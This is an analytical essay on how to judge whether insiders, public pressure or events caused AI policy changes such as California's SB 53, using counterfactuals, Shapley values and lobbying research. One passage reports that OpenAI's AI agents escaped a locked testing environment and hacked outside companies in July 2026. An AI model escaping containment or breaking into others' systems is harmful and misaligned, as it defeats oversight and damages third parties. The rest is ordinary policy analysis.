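# Judging Whether Insiders, Public Pressure or Events Caused a Change in AI Policy or Company Practice

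## What has to be explained, and why the answer is rarely clear

When an AI company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, a legislature passes an AI law, or governments sign a declaration at a summit, several groups usually claim to have helped bring it about. Judging those claims requires working out what caused a single decision. Political scientists, historians and professional evaluators have long faced the same task in other fields, such as health reform and foreign aid. It is especially hard in AI policy because there have been few decisions, they are recent, and much of the work behind them is confidential.

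California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is a typical example. It requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish a safety framework, creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. The advocacy group Economic Security California Action, in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), described the signing as the end of a multi-year campaign it had led with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and two other groups. Newsom's office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), said that the law built on a report by experts the governor had convened. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, had endorsed the bill three weeks earlier and said that it had "long advocated for thoughtful AI regulation". The broadcaster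 KQED was more critical in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

All of these statements can be true at once. A group can campaign for years for a bill that the governor would have signed anyway, and a company can favour regulation in general without having changed any votes. It is also unclear what the parties are claiming credit for. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists amendments that cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Whoever won those changes also shaped the law, but none of the celebratory statements mentions them.

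### The outcomes and the candidate causes

AI policy outcomes differ in who can produce and undo them. A few executives can adopt or withdraw a company commitment, such as a frontier safety framework (a document setting out how an AI company will test for and respond to severe risks from its most capable models). A law needs majorities and a signature, and the process leaves a record of votes, amendments and committee analyses. An executive order, such as the White House order of June 2026, needs approval only from the head of the executive, so fewer people can influence it and the public sees less of the drafting. A summit declaration needs the agreement of every government that signs, so the text tends to move towards what the least willing signatory will accept.

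One outcome can also help cause the next. *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, an article on the news site Maginative, reports that sixteen companies committed to publishing frameworks for severe AI risks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Encode AI, one of SB 53's sponsors, later described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments that the largest developers had already made. Those commitments had earlier origins. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said that METR had formulated the initial version of what such policies require of companies. An explanation of the California law that begins with the campaign for it may therefore miss earlier causes.

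Explanations for any of these outcomes fall into four groups. Insider work means trying to change a decision from within a company or government, or through private, trusted access to the people making it. Newsom's expert group fits this description because he asked for its advice and his office called the law responsive to its recommendations. Outside pressure means trying to change a decision through the press, public opinion, protest, open letters or elections. More than twenty technology and youth-safety organisations wrote to Newsom in support of SB 53, according to KQED.

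Both kinds of effort can look decisive when the decision-maker wanted the outcome anyway, so the decision-maker's own interests form a separate family of explanations. Much of the governor's announcement was about California's share of AI companies, AI jobs and venture capital. With that industry in his state and no comprehensive federal law, he had his own reasons to sign a statute the industry could accept. Anthropic also had its own reasons to support the bill. It already followed its own framework, and eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reported the company's argument that a mandatory rule would stop rivals from rolling back their safety commitments to gain an edge.

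The remaining family of causes is events, above all capability shocks, in which an AI model appears whose abilities alarm officials or the public. The summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to separate events from other causes. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Soon afterwards its chief executive, Sam Altman, until then a leading proponent of fast development, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter on 4 August, and in *Gottheimer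 Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) he cited both the break-ins and the warnings of "the people building them".

The incidents may have persuaded Gottheimer, and the letter then gave him something to endorse. Or the letter may have persuaded him, with the incidents as a convenient example. He may also have wanted mandatory rules all along. The order of dates does not settle the matter, because the employees may have begun drafting the letter before the disclosure, and some of them may have known of the break-ins before the public did. The cause is easier to judge in some other cases. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lead sponsors of three state laws, called the same incidents "a warning shot to us all". These lawmakers had taken up the cause before the summer, so the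 incidents can explain their urgency but not why they first supported such laws.

### What "inside" and "outside" mean

The political scientist Wyn Grant developed the distinction between insider and outsider groups in 1978 in the study of British pressure groups, as Marsh, Toke and colleagues note in *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*. Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin objected in *Interest Groups and Public Policy* (1994, online 2008) that people used the terms both for a group's strategy (how it chooses to act) and for its status (whether officials let it in). A group can act like an insider for years without officials letting it in.

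Later research supports the objection. Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy*, studied climate policymaking in Czechia, Finland, Ireland and Sweden and found that an organisation's type did not determine its tactics. Environmental groups both lobbied and demonstrated, and fossil fuel companies both lobbied and ran media campaigns. Organisations tended to use the same tactics as their collaborators and others who shared their views. But the older view is still partly right. Dür and Mateo, in *Insiders versus Outsiders* (2016), used a large body of European lobbying data and found a recognisable class of insiders, mostly business interests, with direct contacts and good access to executive institutions.

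Whether someone in AI policy counts as an "insider" can depend on at least three separate questions: whether they work privately or publicly, whether they address the executive or the legislature, and whether the institution employs them or merely trusts them. Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) who has worked on both public campaigns and private policy advice, lists several such distinctions and concedes that they usually, but not always, go together. Three common activities show how much they can diverge.

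| Activity | Private or public | Whom it addresses | Relation to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing a member of parliament | Private meeting, often with a public request | Legislature | Neither employed nor, at first, trusted |
| Employee open letter | Public | National government | Employed by the companies, not by the government |
| Outside evaluator with company access | Private, with some published results | Company staff and executives | Trusted, not employed |

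The briefings come from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI. The group had no parliamentary contacts when it began, and says it has since briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office. The meetings are private, but ControlAI asks those it meets to sign a public statement. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI adviser García Martínez, describes how the conversations went. The campaign is both insider work, because it happens in Westminster offices, and outside pressure, because it produces a public list of names.

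The employee letter is harder to classify. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all 1,134 of its first-day signatories worked at companies building frontier models, and they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. To policymakers in Washington, the signatories were outsiders using publicity, but they were insiders at their own companies, and Amodei was one of the decision-makers whom such a letter is normally meant to persuade.

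METR is the reverse case. It is an outside organisation, but AI companies sometimes give it access to unreleased models, and it offers to help companies that are exploring safety policies. By the definitions above, this kind of advice is insider work, while the letter is outside pressure by company insiders. It therefore helps to classify each act without regard to the person's employer. An investigator can then treat a ControlAI briefing as two acts, a private conversation and a public signature, and ask about the effect of each.

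### Three ideas about causes

A counterfactual is what would have happened had one cause been absent and everything else been the same. Suppose a friend's phone call delays a commuter by five minutes and she doesn't catch her train. The call made the difference if the train left on time, because she would have caught it without the call. But if the railway had cancelled the train, she couldn't have caught it anyway.

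Contributing to an outcome means being one of several causes that together produced it. If four people push a stalled car up a ramp and none could have done it alone, each of them contributed, but nobody can tell from the car's position at the top how hard each one pushed.

An outcome is overdetermined when more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. Suppose two neighbours see smoke and both ring the fire brigade. The engine would still have come if only one of them had called, so neither call passes the counterfactual test of "would it have happened without this?", even though the calls are why the engine came. The same could be true of SB 53. If the sponsors' campaign and the expert report were each enough to secure the governor's signature, he would still have signed with only one of them, and neither would count as a cause under that test.

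*What Can We Learn From Qualitative Impact Evaluations* (Sharma Waddington, Umezawa and White, 2025), a review of evaluations of advocacy programmes, points to a stricter definition of a campaign's causal role, in which the campaign may be an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a match dropped in a barn needs dry hay to start a fire, and the hay would not have burned without the match. Together they are enough to burn down the barn, although lightning could also have done so. Many advocacy successes plausibly happen this way, with a campaign as the match and a receptive minister or a recent scandal as the hay. Since advocates also tend to work in coalitions, the reviewers think it is often more sensible to ask whether a programme contributed to a result than whether the result can be attributed to it.

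### Why the evidence is thin

Much of the relevant activity leaves no public trace. Charbel estimates that 70 per cent of CeSIA's work is invisible, mostly private memos and letters to a single policymaker, and guesses that the share inside government administrations is nearer 90. Confidentiality can also be a condition of access. METR explains in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that its staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames and may not comment on AI developers based on non-public information. People who know directly why a company changed course may therefore have promised not to discuss it.

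Official records fill only part of the gap. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings between UK ministers and the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. They found no data on meetings with members of parliament or special advisers, or on informal contacts. The count helps show who had access, but a recorded meeting is not evidence that a minister changed their mind.

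There are also very few cases to compare, and advocates can rarely observe what would have happened without their campaign. Even a good comparison may mislead. Teles and Schmitt, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2011), compared two large American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for limits on carbon emissions. Both had money, long preparation and business support. Congress passed the health bill in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They suggest the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". Nobody can rule that out from two cases that differ in dozens of ways.

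Witnesses are also seldom neutral. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes that the group's work "led to" hearings in the Canadian Parliament. That may well be right, but he runs the organisation and testified at the hearings. Members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI produced the British meeting count, and they openly declare the connection. A reader who works in French AI policy challenged Charbel's account of CeSIA, doubting the group's part in the results. Such accounts can be biased without being dishonest. Sharma Waddington and colleagues describe a "self-importance bias", a general tendency to place oneself or one's organisation at the centre of events and to underrate wider social forces.

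Professional evaluators have these problems too. The same review covered 36 evaluations of Dutch-funded programmes, which cost more than €1.2 billion between 2016 and 2020 and mostly supported lobbying and advocacy. The reviewers had high confidence in the causal findings of two evaluations and medium confidence in nineteen. For 69 per cent of the reported outcomes in one group of programmes, and 82 per cent in the other, they could not tell what the programme had contributed. Few evaluators had tried to rule out other explanations, and the evaluations mostly reported the programmes' successes and left out their failed efforts. Even paid evaluators with access to staff and documents often failed to show what a programme had contributed, so a press release issued on the day of a signing deserves little weight by itself.

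### Who needs to know

Funders have the most immediate use for an answer. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, shut down after about two years because its money ran out. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former staff member reports more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and three occasions on which an office accepted the group's edits to a draft bill, but says "we don't really know" whether the work had an impact. The funders may have let an effective group close. If it was ineffective, though, even a longer list of meetings would have been a poor reason to keep funding it. Charbel worries about a related mistake, that funders will favour work they can see and underfund work done in private.

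When a tactic gets the credit for a victory, other advocates copy it, though it may have worked only under the conditions of that year, or not at all. Teles and Schmitt give the example of flooding Congress with phone calls, which signalled mass support until everybody did it. Copying the wrong tactic can also do damage, because a public campaign may destroy the trust that private access depends on, and a group that gets close to officials can lose its credibility with the public.

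Someone choosing a career has several years of working life at stake. The AI safety movement has historically favoured what Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, calls an "inside game", with jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks. Whether that was wise depends partly on whether people in those jobs changed decisions that would otherwise have gone the other way. Historians can wait longer for an answer, but they depend on the records participants leave. In thirty years they will easily find an organisation that publishes annual impact reports, but they may not find the civil servant who rewrote a paragraph the night before a summit unless somebody asks the people who were there while they still remember.

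## Stating the outcome, the counterfactual and each party's share

The question of whether a campaign "caused" SB 53 is too vague to answer, because several aspects of the law could have turned out differently. California might have passed no law on frontier AI, passed the same one two years later, or kept the original $10 million maximum penalty. The law could still go unenforced. The group that mattered most for one of these aspects may have had nothing to do with another.

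### Splitting the outcome

An evaluator can usefully separate four outcomes in almost any policy change: whether a rule exists, when it arrived, how strict it is and whether anyone enforces it. The amendments to California's SB 53 that cut the penalty and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections made the law weaker, but may also have made it easier to sign. If a company asked for those amendments and then endorsed the result, it made a law more likely but also weaker. An evaluator who records only one of these actions will count the company as simply an ally or an opponent.

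Enforcing a law involves different people from passing it. Enforcement depends on later budgets and on who holds office when a violation comes to light, so campaigners who won the vote can lose much of what they wanted even if the text doesn't change. The same distinction between adoption and enforcement applies to executive orders, such as the White House order of June 2026.

Lawyers also have to decide in how much detail to describe an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes one approach, from the commentary to an American model criminal code, in which a court asks whether a house would have burned where, when and in the manner that it did without the defendant's fire, rather than whether it would have burned down at all. With enough detail, however, even trivial contributions count as causes. An aide who moved a comma in SB 53 would be a cause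 of the law, because without the aide its text would be slightly different. A sensible limit is to ignore differences that don't change what a developer has to do.

### Writing the counterfactual

Suppose someone destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. Whether he would have lived otherwise depends, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, on whether anyone would have thought to throw the life preserver, and thrown it far enough and in time. It also depends on what we imagine in place of the destruction. The life preserver might be hanging ready on its hook, or the heavy seas might already have wrecked it.

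Claims about advocacy, such as "Without the sponsors there would be no SB 53", usually leave out exactly who is missing, from what date, and what fills the gap. Suppose the bill's sponsoring organisations had stopped all work on frontier AI on 1 January 2025, their staff had moved to other state issues, and no funder had paid for a replacement campaign. Would California still have had, by the end of 2025, a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks? Informed people could each put a probability on that and, if they disagreed, find out why.

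A party's importance can depend on the date from which the counterfactual removes it. Removing METR from January 2025 onward leaves in place the company commitments made at Seoul, which SB 53 later codified. Removing it before it first drafted such policies might remove the commitments as well, or another organisation might have drafted something similar. METR could therefore have been important under the earlier date even if it was irrelevant under the later one.

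A counterfactual should include how others would have acted if the party had stayed out. The most common mistake is to assume that they would have done just what they did. *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019), a forum essay about dividing credit among charities, gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. If the foundation had stayed out, Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets, but it instead spent that money on something half as valuable. The foundation's effect is therefore worth $750,000, which is its own $1 million, minus the $500,000 of nets the department would have bought, plus the $250,000 of good the department did elsewhere. Similarly, when an advocacy group takes up a bill that another group was ready to sponsor, the calculation should include what the other group did instead that year.

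Removing one act at a time from the counterfactual, such as ControlAI's private briefings or its public list of names, is also better than removing a whole organisation, because a funder needs to know which acts were worth paying for.

### Changes that only came sooner

If California would have passed the law anyway in 2027, the sponsors caused its timing but not its existence. Courts accept this as causation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defendant's fire burns down a building shortly before a second fire would have, and the defendant still counts as the cause because the building burned earlier than it otherwise would have.

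An evaluator also needs to know how much sooner the law came because of the campaign. Suppose that, without the campaign, there was an even chance that the law would have come two years later and an even chance that it would not have come within the ten years the evaluator cares about. The campaign then gained an average of six years of the law (half of two plus half of ten). Those years may differ in value. If the technology is changing quickly, the law may be useful mainly in its early years, or it may arrive before there is much to regulate.

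Some evidence on how often defeated proposals return comes from a very different field, local American referendums on preserving open land. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studied 1,640 of these referendums. It compared towns where a first referendum barely passed with towns where it barely failed, since the result of such a close vote is close to chance. The towns where it barely failed later passed about 0.28 more referendums on average than the towns where it barely passed, and second attempts succeeded about half the time. A narrow win therefore added only about 0.72 of a passed referendum over the period, because the losing towns partly caught up in later votes.

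That number doesn't apply to AI laws, because a town can often put nearly the same proposal back on the ballot, while supporters of an AI bill have to win a majority again after the technology and the politics have changed. But the study is a good reason not to assume that a defeated bill will never come back, or that a victory was worthless because the bill would have come back.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

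A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it was enough to produce the outcome in the circumstances. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) turns both ideas into probabilities. If a campaign and a law both happened, the probability of necessity is the chance that there would have been no law without the campaign. If neither happened, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that a campaign would have produced the law. Groups claiming credit are mostly claiming necessity, while someone deciding whether to run the same campaign in a state without such a law is more interested in sufficiency.

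"It would have happened anyway" means that an act wasn't necessary for the outcome, but people often take it to mean that the act didn't cause the outcome. When an outcome is overdetermined, an act can cause it without being necessary, as with the two neighbours who both rang the fire brigade. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act. But when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, Anglo-American courts set that test aside and hold both culpable fire-starters liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

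Legislative outcomes are often overdetermined. If a bill needs 41 votes and gets 50, no single vote was necessary, so by the "but for" test none of the 50 legislators helped to pass it. The test based on sufficient sets, which the match and the hay illustrated, gives a better answer here because each vote was a necessary part of some group of 41 that was enough to pass the bill.

The phrase also covers two different situations. In one, the rival cause had already produced the outcome, as it would have if the expert report alone had convinced Newsom to sign. In the other, the rival cause had not yet taken effect, like the late fire or a campaign that another group had planned for the following year. An investigator who hears that a law would have happened anyway should ask whose efforts would have produced it, and by when.

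The "but for" test can also count too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a railway that wrongfully delays a train, which much later and further down the line runs into a flood. The damage would not have happened without the delay, yet few people would say the delay caused it. Similarly, if a lobbyist stalls an AI bill until an accident makes it popular and it passes, the test would count the stalling as a cause of its passage.

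### Two campaigns and one bill

Analysts usually can't prove what a governor or legislature would otherwise have done, so it helps to work with probabilities. Suppose insiders and outsiders can each campaign for a bill, and its chance of passing depends on which of them do. The numbers below are invented. In the overlapping case, either campaign alone raises the chance of passage as much as both together.

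| Who is active | Chance of passage when the campaigns reinforce each other | Chance of passage when they overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insiders only | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Outsiders only | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When the insider and outsider campaigns reinforce each other, they raise the chance of the change from 0.1 to 0.7, a gain of 0.6. The chance would have been 0.2 without the insiders and 0.3 without the outsiders, so removing the insiders lowers it by 0.5 and removing the outsiders lowers it by 0.4. If both groups put these figures in their annual reports, their claims will add up to 0.9, which is 50% more than the total gain, although neither report would be false. Insiders alone add 0.2 and outsiders alone add 0.1. The other 0.3 appears only when both are at work, and each group has counted all of it.

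The Shapley value divides the gain among the parties so that their shares add up to the total. Each party's share is the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. With two parties there are two orders. If the insiders join first, they add 0.2 and the outsiders then add 0.4. If the outsiders join first, they add 0.1 and the insiders then add 0.5. The insiders' share is therefore 0.35 and the outsiders' is 0.25, which together make 0.6.

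When the campaigns overlap, either one alone would raise the chance of the change from 0.1 to 0.7, and adding the other would raise it no further. Removing just one would therefore make no difference, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, although together they raised the chance by 0.6. The Shapley value averages what a campaign adds when it joins first and when it joins second. Here those amounts are 0.6 and zero, so each campaign's value is 0.3.

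All these figures describe the chances before the vote. Once the bill has passed, people want to know how likely it is that a particular campaign was necessary. Tian and Pearl show that this probability is at least 1 − p/q, where p is the chance of passage without the campaign and q is the chance with it. For the reinforcing campaigns, that gives 1 − 0.2/0.7, or about 0.71, for the insiders and 1 − 0.3/0.7, or about 0.57, for the outsiders. Both exceed the civil-law standard of "more probable than not". These values are exact only if a campaign never defeats a bill that would otherwise have passed. If campaigns can provoke a backlash, the true probabilities may be higher.

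The formula also requires that nothing else affects both whether a campaign runs and whether the bill passes. An investigator who estimates the chances from records of real bills can seldom assume this, because advocates tend to pick bills that already look likely to pass. Simply comparing bills with and without campaigns would then make the campaigns look more necessary than they were.

### Past credit and the next dollar

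Sempere argues for Shapley values by setting four conditions that a measure of impact should meet. The shares should add up to the total, equal parties should get equal shares, the order in which parties arrive should not matter, and a party that never adds anything should get nothing. Only the Shapley value meets all four. Counterfactual effects do not always add up to the total. They sum to more than the total when several parties are each necessary, and to zero for Newton and Leibniz, since either would have invented calculus without the other.

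He also recommends using Shapley values to decide what to do. In an example he borrows, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. If they go by counterfactual impact, both prefer the joint project, because each is counterfactually responsible for all 15 units, and they produce 15 units instead of 20. If they go by Shapley values, they choose the separate projects, because each gets 10 units of credit for those and only 7.5 for the joint one.

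Now suppose that Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project and can't get the money back. Alice can complete that project, which would produce 15 units of value, or fund her own, which would produce 10 and waste Bob's money. If she still credits herself with only 7.5 for the joint project, she will choose her own, and the total will be lower. Defenders of Shapley values reply that Bob's payment is now part of the situation, so Alice should no longer count him as a party. That seems right, but she then has to work out what other people will do before she can apply the method, and once she has done that, an ordinary counterfactual gives her the same answer.

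The essay *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) makes a related case against dividing credit, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Four people are all needed to save a hundred lives, but one of them could go elsewhere and save fifty alone. Dividing the credit equally gives each person only twenty-five lives, which favours leaving. But if the other three will turn up regardless, leaving means fifty people live instead of a hundred. On the essay's account, Alice and Bob in the earlier puzzle go wrong only by misjudging each other. If Bob would fund a separate project whenever Alice did, her real choice is between 15 units and 20.

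The essay objects to equal division, and Shapley shares need not be equal, but the objection applies to any rule that has people choose by their share of a joint result. The essay's claim that Parfit settled the matter in 1984 is slightly oversimplified. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew part of his earlier argument, the claim that we sometimes need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. He had come to think that we never do, which puts even more weight on the effects of each act.

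A reader's comment under the 2026 essay seems to resolve most of the dispute by separating dividing credit for a past outcome from deciding what to do next. Shapley values suit dividing credit. A funder who wants to reward groups for a law they won together, or to compare their records, needs shares that add up. If two groups had each done enough to win alone, a funder who paid only for counterfactual effects would give them both nothing.

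A funder deciding where to put the next dollar needs the counterfactual. When the campaigns reinforce each other, starting the insider campaign adds 0.5 if the outsiders are already at work and 0.2 if they aren't, so the Shapley value of 0.35 is wrong in both cases. When the campaigns overlap, the first adds 0.6 and the second adds nothing, but a funder who read the Shapley values as returns would pay for both. Even the 0.5 is the effect of a whole campaign compared with none, while an extra dollar usually goes to an existing campaign, where it may achieve much less.

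Shapley values also depend on who counts as a party, which is a weakness even when they are used only to record past credit. Suppose the outsiders in the reinforcing case are two organisations, and neither achieves anything without the other. Each then gets 0.15 and the insiders get 0.30. The outsiders' combined share has risen from 0.25 to 0.30, although nothing has changed except how they are counted. Adding the governor, without whom nothing passes, changes the division again, and he gets half of the full 0.7 chance of passage. Sempere reports the same effect in a made-up vaccination programme, where a charity's share drops from 250,000 people to about 45,000 once he counts the government as ten agencies instead of one. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of parties. Ten organisations form 1,024 combinations, and an evaluator would need a chance of passage for each, though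 nearly all of them never occurred.

### Removing a whole movement

The effect of a movement is not the sum of the effects of its separate organisations. Each group might be replaceable by another, and so have a counterfactual effect of zero, even though the change would not have happened without the movement. Or the groups may have worked hard and well for a result that events would have produced without any of them.

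In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, published by Tech Policy Press, Leicht (2024) doubts that the two years of advocacy after ChatGPT's release made comprehensive safety legislation by about 2028 much more likely. Advocates made AI risk better known, but he expects that medium-sized harms would have done so anyway on many paths to dangerous AI. He weighs this gain against the drawbacks of early campaigning, above all the organised and well-funded opposition that the fight over California's failed SB 1047 brought together.

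He specifies the outcome well, with a date and a level of strictness, but not the size of the effect. "Not much higher" could describe a rise from 10 to 12 per cent or from 10 to 20, and the larger rise would justify a great deal of work. He is also unclear about the counterfactual. In some passages he compares the advocacy with no campaign at all, and in others with a later campaign or one that concentrated on building government bodies such as the AI safety institutes. Early advocacy may have been better than no campaign but worse than one of these other campaigns.

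Early advocacy may have lowered the chance of a later law if the opposition is stronger because advocates moved before they could point to real harms. But if the first serious bill would have roused the same opponents whenever it came, early advocacy only made them organise sooner. The essay doesn't establish which happened, and it would be hard to find out without knowing when and why the opponents first organised.

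Much also depends on whether incidents replace advocacy or make it more effective. Leicht concedes that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous in a sudden jump, without a large warning first. In a later essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he takes that possibility more seriously and writes that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". In that case, there might have been no incident to do the advocates' work for them. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 support his earlier view, since they alarmed politicians without any campaign having to invent a scenario. But news of them also reached state legislators who had already written frontier AI laws. If incidents and prepared legislators reinforce each other, as the two campaigns do in the left-hand column of the table, an incident makes the earlier work more valuable.

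The answer also depends on which outcome is being explained. In the later essay, Leicht says that repeated meetings between safety advocates and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, led to the UK's AI safety institute and to the summit at Bletchley Park, which in turn led to the commitments at Seoul. If he is right, the movement had a large effect on institutions even if its effect on comprehensive legislation was small. The two effects are hard to separate, however, because SB 53 turned commitments like those made at Seoul into law. SB 53 is much narrower than the legislation he had in mind, but on his account it owes something to those early meetings.

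## Choosing a starting probability from research on lobbying

Leicht's account of how Britain got its AI safety institute, in which advocates met Rishi Sunak repeatedly and he then acted, is easy to believe. Most accounts of successful lobbying are, because people start with a policy change and work backwards to what advocates did before it. To judge how likely such a story is before checking its details, an evaluator needs a base rate, which is how often something happens across a class of similar cases. The story starts out likely if governments often create new institutions after meetings like these and seldom create them otherwise, but doubtful if they create them about as often either way. Evidence from the case itself then raises or lowers the estimate.

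AI policy is so new that there are few cases to study, so the best evidence comes from research on lobbying in general, most of it American.

### How often policy changes, and what money adds

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues chose issues through a random sample of lobbyists, whereas researchers usually pick famous fights. They drew the lobbyists from federal disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active organisations, and asked each one to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of clinical social workers in nursing homes. The researchers followed them for about four years, from 1999 to 2002.

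Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. When policy did change, the change was usually large. By the fourth year, 27 issues had seen significant changes and 13 had seen modest ones. On 62 issues, lobbying started before the two-year Congress that the researchers first studied and continued after it. An organisation that works on one issue for six years or more will very often still be working on it when policy changes, whether or not it helped.

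The side with more money, members or well-connected lobbyists got its way on between 45 and 56 per cent of issues, depending on which resource the researchers counted. In their summary of the book, Baumgartner and colleagues say that resources explain under five per cent of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that rich groups often work alongside poor ones, and everybody on a side wins or loses together. Telephone companies fighting an excise tax, for example, recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican-Americans. Another reason is that a strong push for change brings out strong opponents. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources. Defenders of existing policy won six of the seven issues where they had the large advantage, while challengers got a change in only five of the twelve where they had it.

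When the researchers compared each side's resources with its opponents' and held other factors constant, resources mattered somewhat. Moving challengers from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised their chance of some change within two years from 0.17 to 0.32. After four years the effect had disappeared.

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Karam Kang (2016) modelled energy bills and energy lobbying in the US Congress in 2007 and 2008. Kang estimated that lobbying expenditure had a real but very small effect on a policy's chance of enactment. The estimated average return was still above 130 per cent, because the policies were worth so much to the firms. A company's heavy spending on an AI bill is therefore weak evidence that the spending decided whether the bill passed.

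Government officials mattered much more. They made up about 40 per cent of the advocates Baumgartner and colleagues identified, and very few of the officials involved were neutral. Defenders of existing policy had a 0.88 chance of keeping it for two years when the president's administration was not pushing for change, but only a 0.29 chance when it was. Presidents may prefer fights they can win, so some of that gap probably reflects their choice of issues. Even so, the gap is a good reason to treat the decision-maker's own wishes as a serious rival explanation from the start.

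### Who gets what they want

A better-known study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), seems to point the other way. Gilens and Page took 1,779 policy proposals that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They compared what the government did with support among middle-income people, support among the affluent (the 90th percentile of income) and the positions of interest groups. Once they accounted for the affluent and interest groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no relationship with policy. They concluded that a majority that disagrees with economic elites or organised interests generally loses.

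But rich and middle-income people rarely disagree. Using the same data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of both groups were on the same side of 89.6 per cent of the proposals. They disagreed on the other 185, of which the rich won 98 and the middle-income group won 87, a split of 53 to 47 that could easily be chance. The rich did have an edge in getting new policies adopted. Government adopted 37 per cent of the proposals that only the rich favoured and 26 per cent of those that only the middle-income group favoured.

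Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that the middle class and the affluent tend to rank policies in a similar order, even when their levels of support differ. As a result, policy ends up about where it would if politicians had listened to the middle class and ignored the affluent.

These rebuttals don't refute everything in the original. Counting majorities ignores how strongly each group feels, and Branham and colleagues report that when both groups were on the same side, the outcome still leaned about ten percentage points in whichever direction the rich leaned. Middle-income Americans usually got what they wanted when the rich wanted it too, but this could have happened even if they had no influence at all.

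Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests a way to reconcile the finding that organised interests matter with the finding that resources hardly do. The positions of a small top tier of established groups may affect which policies pass, while total spending on the two sides cancels out. This is plausible, but it would be hard to distinguish from the top groups having learned to back policies that were likely to pass anyway.

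American figures may not apply in other countries, as European results show. *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall, 2015) compared what organisations wanted with what happened to 70 European legislative proposals. Business did worse than citizen groups, largely because it was defending existing rules while the European Commission and Parliament wanted new ones. In Washington, by contrast, defending existing policy was one of the best predictors of success.

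### Three measures of influence and how each misleads

Researchers usually measure influence in one of three ways. They ask knowledgeable people who is powerful (reputation), compare what a group wanted with what it got (preference attainment), or trace how a decision was made and look for the group's part in it (process tracing).

Reputation is easy to measure, but it may reflect visibility or size. In the years Baumgartner and colleagues studied, *Fortune* magazine published a "Power 25" of Washington lobbies, based on a survey of legislators, congressional staff, White House aides and lobbyists. The number of these groups on a side had almost no correlation with winning (−0.03 after two years) but was closely correlated with the side's resources, so the respondents seem to have been naming the big organisations. The test is a little unfair to the respondents, because Power 25 groups opposed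 each other on 17 issues and could not all win. Even so, an AI organisation's reputation among other people in AI policy deserves the same suspicion.

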